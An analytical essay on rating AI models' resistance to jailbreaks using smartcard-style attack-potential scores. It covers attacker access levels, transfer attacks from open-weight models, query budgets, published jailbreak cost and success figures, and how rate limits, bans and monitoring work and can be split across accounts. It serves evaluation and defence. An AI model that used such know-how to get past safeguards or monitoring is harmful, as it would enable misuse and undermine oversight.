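The reference works that Campus Cyber and Hub France IA summarised in January 2026 don't provide a comparable certificate for AI models in general. The US standards agency NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, makes 35 recommendations for generative AI, including planning security audits before deployment, but none specifies how strong an attacker the auditors should imitate. ANSSI has experience with that question because it commented on a draft of the fingerprint guide.

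The Common Criteria could accommodate AI models through a *protection profile*, a shared set of security requirements for one class of product. A profile for chatbots would first have to define the target of evaluation. The fingerprint examples mostly concern the recognition mechanism alone, but under the guide, evaluators of real products should consider the complete log-in function, including any limit on failed attempts. Similarly, the target for a chatbot could be the model alone or the whole service, with its filters, request limits and account bans. A certificate for the whole service would not cover attacks by someone who had stolen the weights.

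The scheme would also need an attacker level that some products could meet. If the generic French rating applied to a particular chatbot, a person with modest skills could jailbreak it within a day using public information and standard tools. That attack scores about 3 points under the ordinary Common Criteria table, so the chatbot would fail at every level. Some models are much harder to jailbreak. To show this, their developers would need a rating for each model that accounts for how many requests an attacker can send and what the attacker can see.

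## Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much an attacker learns from a failed attempt to jailbreak a chatbot depends on her access. If she sees only a refusal, she can't tell whether she came close. If she also sees how probable a helpful answer was, she can tell which of two failed attempts came closer. If she has the weights, she can test attacks on her own copy, where nobody is monitoring her. The labels black-box, grey-box and white-box describe these differences in access, but authors disagree about what each label covers.

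### What the attacker gets at each step

| What the attacker gets | What she can do with it | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | Try something, read the answer and try again | Black-box |
| Output probabilities | Tell which of two failed attempts came closer | Black-box or grey-box |
| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input | See effects inside the model even when the answer stays the same | Grey-box if partial, white-box if complete |
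| Gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output | Calculate promising changes instead of guessing | White-box |
| Weights | Do all of the above on her own machines, without limits or monitoring, and alter the model | White-box |

Anyone who has the weights can compute everything else in the table, but an attacker or tester can have access to gradients without having the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes interfaces that would let outside evaluators work with a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

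Access to the filters around a model can be graded in a similar way. An ordinary user sees only that a filter has blocked her message. With more access, she would see the filter's classification of every message, perhaps with a score, and with full access she could test the filter separately from the model. A user's access to the model can differ from her access to the filter. For example, if a company runs an open-weight model behind a private filter, its customers can download the model but know almost nothing about the filter.

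The labels also describe only what an attacker sees, not which version of the model she is using. Charnock and colleagues say an evaluator has black-box access even if she queries a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, or switches off the filters, because she still sees only outputs. But an attacker with a helpful-only model and no filters has no safeguards left to break. Anyone making a claim about black-box attackers therefore needs to specify which version of the model those attackers can query.

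### Where authors draw the lines

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) classes an attacker who sees output probabilities as black-box and puts one who sees only the final output in a separate category. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls access to output probabilities grey-box.

Definitions also differ on fine-tuning. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) and *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) both class it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues do too in their short definition, but their detailed list classes fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box. That list counts fine-tuning as white-box only when users supply their own loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If a developer that sells hosted fine-tuning claims to resist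 all black-box and grey-box attackers, the claim covers customers who fine-tune on their own data only if such access is classed as grey-box.

Authors also have to decide how to label an attack developed with full access to one model and then used on another. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes such attacks in its black-box tests, since the attacker needs no inside access to the target. This is the right choice for a claim about a product, because nobody can stop an attacker from downloading a different model.

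Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, found that "black-box" covered many different situations across 164 attacks on image classifiers. They sorted the attacks by whether the attacker can query the target beforehand, what each reply contains, and the amount and quality of data the attacker starts with.

They also found that the best known attack isn't always stronger when the attacker has more access. They adapted existing methods to an attacker who sees confidence scores for the few most likely labels. The resulting attack was the best so far for that setting, but still worse than attacks that need only the top label. Having the scores can't make an attacker worse off, since she can ignore them. The attack was weaker because researchers had put less work into that setting. An evaluator who tests a grey-box claim only with grey-box attacks could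 therefore overestimate the product's resistance, and should run the black-box attacks as well.

### Access and knowledge of the target

The Common Criteria factor closest to access is knowledge of the target, which grades how closely the developer guards the information an attack needs. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the EU cybersecurity agency's rules for smartcard laboratories, splits the top grade into "critical" and "critical+". For discovering an attack, restricted information adds 2 points, sensitive information 4, critical information 6 and critical+ information 9. Only a few individuals know critical+ information, and outsiders can usually review it only on the developer's premises.

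An AI developer could grade its own secrets in this way. Its published documentation would be public, and a technical guide shared with partners under a non-disclosure agreement would be restricted. Filter settings might be sensitive if only one team can see them. The weights might be critical, but only if the developer protects them physically and limits access to teams that need them. ENISA requires a site audit to confirm the protection of sensitive and critical information. A developer that wants credit for keeping its weights secret would therefore need evidence about its defences against theft, such as an assessment against the RAND security levels.

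Secrecy matters much less once someone has discovered an attack. Under the ENISA rules, the instructions for reusing an attack already include any secret information needed to discover it, so that information adds no further points. If an employee uses inside knowledge to find a jailbreak and posts it online, other people can use the jailbreak without that knowledge.

A developer can withdraw access, for example by no longer returning output probabilities, but it can't take back what people already know about how its filter works. ENISA similarly distinguishes distributing information, after which the developer no longer controls its use, from providing access to it under the developer's control.

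### Should a claim depend on secrecy?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key should have to be secret, because an army can change a key quickly. Nasr and colleagues apply this principle to AI and assume the attacker knows the design of the defence. Designs leak, staff change jobs, and attackers can learn a lot about a defence by experimenting. A defence that works only while nobody understands it may fail suddenly, and the developer may not notice.

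One argument against assuming white-box access in every evaluation is that an AI provider can withhold some things. A customer can't get gradients through a chat window, however clever she is. Assuming white-box access would hold a hosted model to a standard that its actual users can't test, and would give its developer no credit for guarding the weights.

A model's weights don't fit Kerckhoffs's division between design and key. They are secret like a key, but a developer can't replace them quickly, and a similar model may be available for anyone to study. Their size also makes them much harder to leak than a design. A reasonable compromise is to assume that attackers know the design, and to rely on access limits only where the developer can show that it enforces them.

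Two experiments measured how much an attacker gains from knowing about a defence. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that Uber uses to keep its AI agents to their intended tasks. They gave AI attackers one of three levels of knowledge: the general architecture, the exact model and prompt structure, or the word-for-word list of requests the filter allows. Knowing the exact model didn't help attackers who already knew a filter was there. The list helped most, but the filter still blocked more than 85% of the strongest attacker's attacks, compared with at least 90% in the other scenarios.

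These figures probably overstate how well the filter works, because the AI attackers refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks. Pal and colleagues consider a leak of the list unlikely, but a patient customer could presumably reconstruct some of it by noting which requests get through.

Nasr and colleagues found a larger effect with MELON, a defence that relies partly on a hidden prompt. Their automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. Secrecy therefore stopped about one in five attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is useful but far from enough to claim that the defence is secure.

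### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

MELON was one of 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The defences target jailbreaks or *prompt injections*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model to resist known attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and two rely on secret information. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, often on a fixed set of known attacks.

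The researchers instead chose a type of attack for each defence and adapted it. They had three automated types and held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, rather than how much effort it took to break. That aim is hard to reconcile with any system of graded attackers.

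The attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Against one defence, standard attacks had succeeded 2% of the time, and these succeeded 96% of the time. The PIGuard filter did better than most but still let 71% of attacks through. People and an automated search both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. The best individual who tried them all succeeded in 75%.

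Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, had already warned in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) that adaptive attackers might get around any single published defence, and they recommended combining several measures. None of the 12 defences in the later study was an identity check or an account ban, so the study doesn't show how well those would have slowed the attackers.

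White-box access made little difference in this study. The researchers used gradients against only one defence and succeeded 96% of the time, while an attack without gradients succeeded against the same defence 98% of the time. The people in the competition had no gradients or probabilities and weren't told which defences they faced, but they could watch the AI agent's reasoning and actions, which a real attacker often can't. However, when an attack with little access already succeeds 98% of the time, more access can hardly improve on it. Researchers need targets that are harder to break to measure how much access helps.

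### What extra access was worth in 2026

Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, attacked one OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, through two interfaces. The model had to choose from a fixed list of answers, such as the departments that could handle a complaint. The attacker could add text to the complaint to try to make the model choose a particular wrong answer. One interface returned a probability for every option, while the other, an ordinary chat interface, returned only the answer.

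| | With probabilities | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that produced the chosen wrong answer | 88.2% | 76.5% |
| Cases in which the attacker could produce every wrong answer | 77.2% | 45.2% |
| Cost per success | $0.0067 | $0.0478 |

Removing the probabilities doubled the attacker's failure rate, from 11.8% to 23.5%, and made each success cost about seven times as much, though still less than five cents. The chat attacker got rough probabilities by asking the same question nine times and counting the answers, which made up for much of the missing information. Withholding probabilities therefore works partly by forcing the attacker to use more queries, and it protects much less if she has plenty of them.

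The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the probabilities. Birur and colleagues point out that the interfaces differed in four ways, including their hidden instructions and whether they showed the model the names of the options. Their only evidence that the underlying model was the same is that both interfaces reported the same model name.

*VisualJevBench* (2026) made a cleaner comparison on a model that answers set questions about images. Removing the scores from the attacker's feedback, with the same query budget, lowered the average success rate by 12.12 percentage points. The two experiments found effects of nearly the same size. But both tested models that must choose an answer, and a chatbot that can refuse might behave differently.

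### When testers have more access than attackers

Smartcard laboratories often test a product with help that a criminal wouldn't have. An *open sample* is a test copy with some protections switched off, which the manufacturer gives to evaluators but not customers. Evaluators can use it to look for a chip's weak spots without setting off the defences that would destroy the chip. ENISA expects tests of a new chip to take about three months of one person's work, and open samples let a laboratory find in that time what might take an attacker much longer.

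AI evaluators have even less time. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside organisations had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, although under the EU code of practice at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Giving testers more access than attackers have is one way to compensate. But if a red team uses white-box access to break a model, the developer can object that no customer could have done the same.

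ENISA handles this objection by having the laboratory rate the attack twice. One rating covers what the evaluators did, plus points for how hard it would be to get an open sample: 0 if it is public, 2 if restricted, 5 if sensitive and 9 if critical. The other is an estimate of what an attacker would need without the sample. The lower rating normally counts, because an attacker would take the easier route, even if that means stealing a sample or bribing someone for one. ENISA expects the two ratings to be close and asks for further analysis if they aren't.

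The same rule could apply to a red team that has white-box access to a model sold as black-box. ENISA already treats a chip that exposes internal data through a test interface as an open sample, and access to weights is similar. Suppose the team finds a universal jailbreak in three weeks. It estimates from its measurements that an outsider would need six months, more than 100 accounts and more expensive computers. A few of the developer's teams and one contractor have strictly controlled access to the weights, so the protection of the weights counts as sensitive. The smartcard table has no row for accounts, so this example treats them like copies of a card.

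| Factor | Red team, with weights | Outsider, without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery: time | Under a month, 3 | Over four months, 6 |
| Discovery: expertise | Expert, 5 | Expert, 5 |
| Discovery: knowledge | Public, 0 | Public, 0 |
| Discovery: accounts | Fewer than 10, 0 | More than 100, 3 |
| Discovery: equipment | Specialised, 3 | Bespoke, 5 |
| Discovery: open sample | Sensitive, 5 | Not required, 0 |
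| Reuse: equipment | Standard, 2 | Standard, 2 |
| Reuse: all other factors | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 21 |

The model's rating depends on the lower total, 18. On the smartcard scale, 16 to 20 points mean the product resists Basic attackers, and 21 to 24 mean it resists Enhanced-Basic ones. If the developer stopped sharing the weights with the contractor and protected them well enough to reach the critical grade, the red team's total would rise to 22. The outsider's 21 would then be the lower total, and the model would be rated as resisting Enhanced-Basic attackers. Better protection against theft can therefore improve a model's rating against misuse, but only until the outsider's route becomes the easier one.

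The six-month figure is the least reliable in the table because it estimates work that nobody has done. ENISA warns that a laboratory may fail a product unfairly if it underestimates how hard an attack would be without an open sample. An AI developer is tempted to make the opposite error and exaggerate how long outsiders would need. A second red team with only a customer's access could provide a better estimate. Its members should be new to the model family, since anyone who has studied the previous version's weights would have an advantage. ENISA similarly requires a laboratory that gained an advantage from open samples in an earlier evaluation to carry the points for those samples over to the new rating.

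### The "not practical" exception

ENISA discards the lower rating, obtained with the open sample, if the attack would be "not practical" without the sample, meaning that an attacker couldn't carry it out within a useful time. It then treats the product as resisting the attack at the highest level. For this to apply, the open sample must also not be publicly available, and the developer must formally declare that users can't activate the same function on the products they buy. If the developer later withdraws or changes that declaration, the laboratory has to reassess the product.

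This exception clearly applies to an attack that changes an AI model's activations while it is answering. A customer can't do that through a chat window, however good her instructions are. The experiment may show that the model has dangerous knowledge without showing that a customer can access it.

The exception fits much less well when a red team uses white-box access to find a piece of text that anyone could type. The developer would have to show that no outsider could find that text, or another that works equally well, soon enough for it to be useful. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues held, people without inside access succeeded in every scenario, which is a reason to doubt such a claim. Accepting the exception in the example above would lift the model from Basic to the top of the scale, and a developer shouldn't get that result just because its own testers couldn't think of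 another route.

### Practising on a similar model

An attacker without an open sample may be able to buy a *sibling product* instead, which is ENISA's term for a product already on the market that shares useful features with the product under test but has fewer protections or more functions. If a sibling offers the feature that made the open sample useful, the laboratory has to lower the points for the sample. If anyone can buy the sibling but it isn't publicly known that it can replace the open sample, the sample earns 2 points for the effort of discovering this.

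An open-weight model that resembles a commercial one could be a sibling in this sense, even if another company made it. In the example, the red team's access to the weights was worth 5 points. If an open-weight model were equally good for practice, and few people knew this, those 5 points would become 2 and the total would fall from 18 to 15, which is too low to resist even a Basic attacker. The commercial developer could then lose the rating even if it had guarded its own weights perfectly.

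The rating therefore depends on how well attacks carry over from one model to another, and the evidence is mixed. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) developed attacks on a small open-weight model. With these attacks, GPT-5's rate of harmful answers rose only from 24% to 26%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 30% to 20%. But in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), attacks developed on another small open-weight model succeeded 64.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four commercial models are now old, so neither result is strong evidence about the strongest models on sale today.

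In the second study, the attacker's method also greatly affected the success rate. With the same practice model and the same target, o4-mini, the rate ranged from 2.0% for an older method to 64.0% for the new one. A developer that had tested only the older method might have concluded that the open-weight model was no use for practising attacks on o4-mini.

Similarity between the models also matters, but researchers disagree about how. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) found that attacks on smaller models carried over quite effectively to larger ones in the same family. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), the largest open-weight model was much less vulnerable to attacks that had worked on smaller or different models. *JailBound* (2026) practised attacks on a mid-sized Alibaba model and reported average success rates between 24% and 57% on ten other open-weight models from Alibaba and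 Meta. The rates were lowest for commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's were in between.

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who prepares many different attacks, unless they all fail for the same reason. She can prepare them all on her own computer, so the developer sees only her final attempts on the commercial model.

A developer that claims its model resists black-box attackers should therefore let its red team practise on any publicly downloadable model, and repeat the test when a model closer to its own is released. The team also needs to adapt its attacks to the target. When Birur and colleagues took attacks developed through one interface and replayed them unchanged through another, only 28.0% worked, even though both interfaces apparently led to the same model. Attacks developed for the second interface worked 76.5% of the time. A test that only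 replays attacks from an open-weight model could miss most of what an attacker would achieve by practising on that model first and then adjusting the attacks on the real target.

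## Query budgets and the cost of a successful attack

An attacker who practises on a similar model needs fewer requests to the real one. A developer can't limit that practice, but it can limit how many requests its own servers answer. How much this helps depends on how often a single request succeeds and whether the attacker learns from her failures.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in q attempts is

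1 − (1 − p)^q,

where (1 − p)^q is the chance that all q attempts fail. Suppose p is 0.00001, or one in 100,000. An attacker with a budget of 1,000 requests then has about a 1% chance of success. If she opens 50 accounts and sends 1,000 requests from each, her chance is about 39%, although no account has exceeded its limit.

A rate limit is also weaker than a limit on total requests. At 100 requests a day, a single account can send 36,500 in a year, which gives a 31% chance of at least one success at the same p.

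Testers need many failed attempts to show that p is this small. If 10,000 attempts all fail, p could still be as high as 0.0003 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 requests would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. To support a claim that this attacker's chance is at most 1%, testers would need about 300,000 failed attempts in a row.

### When attempts depend on one another

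The formula overestimates the chance of success if attempts tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a certain weakness. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 1,000 if the weakness exists, and no attempt can succeed otherwise. The average success rate is again one in 100,000, but 50,000 requests now give a 1% chance of success instead of 39%.

Asking the same question repeatedly is an attack of this kind. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI sent 360 harmful requests to each of four models, ten times per request, without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once for 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol for one each, and Claude Fable 5 for none. Repetition therefore achieved little, at least over ten tries.

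The formula gives too low a figure if the attacker learns from the replies. A thief who has to guess a four-digit PIN may need 10,000 tries. If the keypad showed her which digits were right, she would need at most ten. A chatbot's refusals reveal less, but they can still show an attacker which approach to drop.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single-message attacks with attacks over several turns on 15 models. With several turns, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, but it fell for three Amazon models. Extra independent tries could never lower the chance of success, so turns in a conversation aren't equivalent to independent tries. A query budget for attackers who adapt has to be based on tests in which the testers also adapt.

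Large query budgets also make grading errors more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well the model, without its production filters, withstood attackers with different budgets who adapt during a conversation. OpenAI expects the results to vary more at high budgets, because the automated grader also has to be right every time. If a grader wrongly marks 2.3% of harmless answers as harmful, it has about a 90% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers, so someone has to check apparent successes before counting them.

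### What FAR.AI measured

Timm and colleagues estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, rather than estimating p for single requests. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

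The 360 requests covered five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that two outside experts had reviewed, and half were higher-level requests with an obvious harmful purpose. Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three rounds:

| Round | Requests per domain | Success rate needed |
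|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 | 50% |
| 3 | 72 | 75% |

A candidate that passed all three rounds in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak for that model.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
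| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |

The formula for repeated attempts works for whole candidates as well as single requests. An attacker who tests ten random candidates has about a 48% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and a 17% chance for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's skill mattered far more than the number of attempts, since 77% of expert-built candidates worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of random ones.

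FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 by describing it as working in every domain tested. The technical report counts jailbreaks that work in a single domain, and none of the 1,500 candidates was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### How marking errors affect the count

Three automated evaluators marked the answers for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and an answer counted as a success only if it passed all three. To check the evaluators, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand and reviewed the disagreements. The evaluators had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

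Missing a quarter of the successes can push a technique below the 75% threshold. If the errors were spread evenly, a technique that actually worked on 90% of requests would score only 69%. In biology, where the evaluators missed a third of the successes, even a technique that always worked would score about 67%. The errors can't be that even, because ten expert-built candidates did pass in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Filters could also explain the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology, since those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 81% to 100% of the plain biology requests before the model could answer. Still, the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows.

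Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros for the two strongest models. The red team labelled 200 answers from those models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after review found no successful jailbreaks among them. The researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so a "success" means a specific and relevant answer that might still contain mistakes.

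### How to price a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they had spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they had found. However, an attacker needs only one jailbreak, has to make sure that it works reliably, and gains little from ten near-copies of the same idea. An appendix to the report therefore models an attacker who tests random candidates one at a time and stops at the first reliable one.

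She tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. She tries the survivors on 103 requests in total, which is enough to distinguish a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. Her expected cost is

price per request × requests per candidate × candidates tested × correction for near-copies.

Suppose a request costs 5 cents and 10% of candidates survive the first test. The attacker then needs an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per candidate, which cost about 88 cents. If one candidate in 50 is universal, she can expect to spend about $44. If the successful candidates are so alike that the correction doubles the cost, the expected total is about $88.

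This method gives quite different costs from the simple average. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, the announcement's average is $24 per universal jailbreak. The appendix's estimates are $206 for an attacker who screens candidates first and $954 for one who runs the full test on every candidate. All three figures are for the same model, domain and pool of techniques. The ranking of the models was the same under every setting the researchers tried, so it is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

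### What a failed search can show

The formula would divide by zero for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because no candidate worked on either model. Timm and colleagues instead estimate how common universal jailbreaks could be even though none were found. If more than about 0.3% of random candidates worked, 1,000 straight failures would be less than 5% likely. An attacker would therefore have to test at least 333 candidates on average to find one that works. The researchers convert this kind of limit into a cost of more than $14,200.

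This is a lower bound because the true share could be anywhere from zero to 0.3%. If it is zero, the attacker will never succeed by this method at any cost. The bound also applies only to the average cost, so an individual attacker could succeed for less. If the share were exactly 0.3%, an attacker with the budget to test only 33 candidates would still have about a 9% chance of success.

The $14,200 figure may be too high. The report gives the same bound whether an attacker first screens candidates on eight requests or always runs the full test on 103. If nearly every candidate fails the screen, as expected with a very robust model, the formula should give the screening attacker a bound about a tenth as high.

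The study's biggest gap is that it excluded attacks that adapt to the target, which the researchers say can work especially well against the most robust models. Running these attacks on so many candidates would have taken too many resources, but an attacker who cares about only one model would need to run them only on that model.

Other testers did break Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* reported that someone had bypassed its restrictions on cyberattacks within days. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* tested a catalogue of known attacks on successive Anthropic models and found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, where Anthropic suspended access during the test. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about a month later, so Anthropic may have fixed some of these weaknesses,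 and 0DIN may count less general attacks as working. But both reports show why failing to break a model with one set of techniques doesn't establish that it is safe from other techniques.

### The Minimal Standard

Timm and colleagues use their set of attacks to define the *FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. To meet it, a model's safeguards must prevent any known or easily discovered version of these attacks from reliably producing usable help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. The researchers chose attacks that developers can stop with publicly described defences, which several companies already use. They recommend several layers of defence, so that a filter can catch what the model's training misses.

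This makes the standard more useful for finding bad safeguards than for certifying good ones. A model that fails has weaknesses its developer could have fixed at reasonable cost, while passing shows only that the model resisted an attacker who uses common techniques and doesn't adapt. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, which would be a reasonable first filter.

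Some newer models are still easy to break. In November 2026, FAR.AI researchers tested the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model gave harmful help in response to 0.3% of direct requests, but up to 99.4% with one reusable technique. A success rate per request therefore means little without a description of the attack method.

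### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. To count, the jailbreak must draw out answers about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological misuse, finding a jailbreak took ten minutes of expert work on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

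The testers could break the first model by finding and applying a publicly known weakness, but they had to invent a new attack for the second. With only one search time per model, luck could also explain much of the difference. If search times vary as much as waiting times for a random event, the 90% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 2 to 800. The improvement is probably real, but "fortyfold" is not a precise rate of progress.

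It also doesn't apply to all models or all kinds of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports that testers needed five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributes better safeguards to investment in engineering rather than smarter models. The institute's data support this, since models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

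Attack times reported in 2026 are still measured in hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, this jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

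According to the security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. In February 2026, the institute had announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

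FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with the institute's results, because the institute's experts could invent attacks and adapt them to the target, while FAR.AI's candidate attacks were fixed in advance. OpenAI had also patched the known attacks before FAR.AI ran its tests. Still, a buyer who saw only FAR.AI's results would get a very different impression of how safe these models are from one who saw only the institute's.

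OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, may take longer to break. OpenAI describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer exchanges, but that comparison doesn't establish how many hours an expert would need.

### Dollars, hours and requests

These units measure different resources, and each can change while the safeguards stay the same.

| Unit | Who can measure it | What can lower it without any change to the safeguards |
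|---|---|---|
| Requests | The company that runs the model | Practice on another model, or better use of replies |
| Dollars | Anyone who knows the prices | A price cut, or a free toolkit for building attacks |
| Expert hours | Whoever employs the expert | A more skilled expert, or help from AI |

Under FAR.AI's formula, a developer that halves the price of its model also halves the cost of breaking it, because the formula includes only what the attacker pays for requests. It assumes that she already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and it excludes her time and any accounts she loses. This works for comparing models, but a criminal starting from nothing would have to spend more.

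FAR.AI's first round of testing took 40,000 requests per model for the random candidates alone. That works out to a rough minimum of 630 requests per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and 2,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting the later rounds. A limit of 1,000 requests per account would therefore hardly protect Grok 4.5, though it might delay an attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Expert hours are harder to convert to dollars because salaries vary so much. The Star reports that most of the institute's staff earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Over 1,800 working hours, that is about $108 an hour, so six hours cost roughly $650. Many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies, and at $2 million a year, the same six hours would cost about $6,700. Both figures are below the $14,200 that FAR.AI's fixed attacks would cost, so hiring an expert could be the cheaper way to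 attack a strong model. The attacker would still have to find someone with the right skills who was willing to help.

So far, computing power hasn't replaced this expertise very well. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an AI chip, in an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. If renting such a chip costs about a dollar an hour, that search cost around $700,000. The institute's testers still found jailbreaks in every round before launch. A developer therefore can't claim to resist all attackers with less than $700,000 just because its own automated search cost that much.

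A bounded claim is best stated with a separate limit for each unit and a probability. "An expert with 40 hours, $5,000 and 10,000 requests has less than a 5% chance of success" is more informative than an average cost. Separate limits also let a tester see which one an attacker reached first. If the attacker ran out of requests after two hours, a larger request budget might have changed the result, but more time would not have.

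### Who can enforce a budget

Only the company that runs a model can limit requests to it. For a hosted model, that company is usually the developer or a cloud provider that resells access. Nobody can enforce a limit on someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

A rate limit is the easiest measure to apply, but it mainly slows an attack down. It works best with monitoring, because the developer can use the extra time to notice the attack and close the account. In the New York Times article that The Star republished, the institute's team sent thousands of automated requests to a chatbot before it gave instructions for making a biological weapon. A company that noticed so many suspicious requests from one customer could have stopped that customer much earlier.

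Bans make requests more expensive. Suppose a monitor detects 2% of an attacker's attempts and the developer closes an account after the first detection. An account then lasts for 50 attempts on average, so the attacker needs about 1,000 accounts to make the 50,000 attempts in the earlier example. If each account costs $10 to set up, the bans add $10,000 to the cost of a 39% chance of success. An identity check that raises the price of an account to $200 would increase the added cost to $200,000.

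Strict bans also hurt honest customers. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, a customer who sends 10,000 of them has a 63% chance of losing her account. Developers can respond more gradually. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI made the cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. It also lets customers retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

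*GPT-5.6 The System Card* quotes OpenAI as saying that it also uses account-level signals and gives different customers different access. This lets it reserve the most sensitive abilities for trusted defenders, such as security professionals. But an attacker's query budget then depends on the type of account she can get, and a trusted customer's stolen account could be more useful to her than dozens of new ones.

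A query limit on each account caps an attacker's total queries only if the developer can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. OpenAI's automated systems look for unsafe patterns across conversations, which makes it harder to hide an attack by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. An attacker with 50 accounts can also split the attack among them, so the developer has to compare accounts, for instance by payment details or similarities between requests. Criminals can use stolen identities to make their accounts harder to link.

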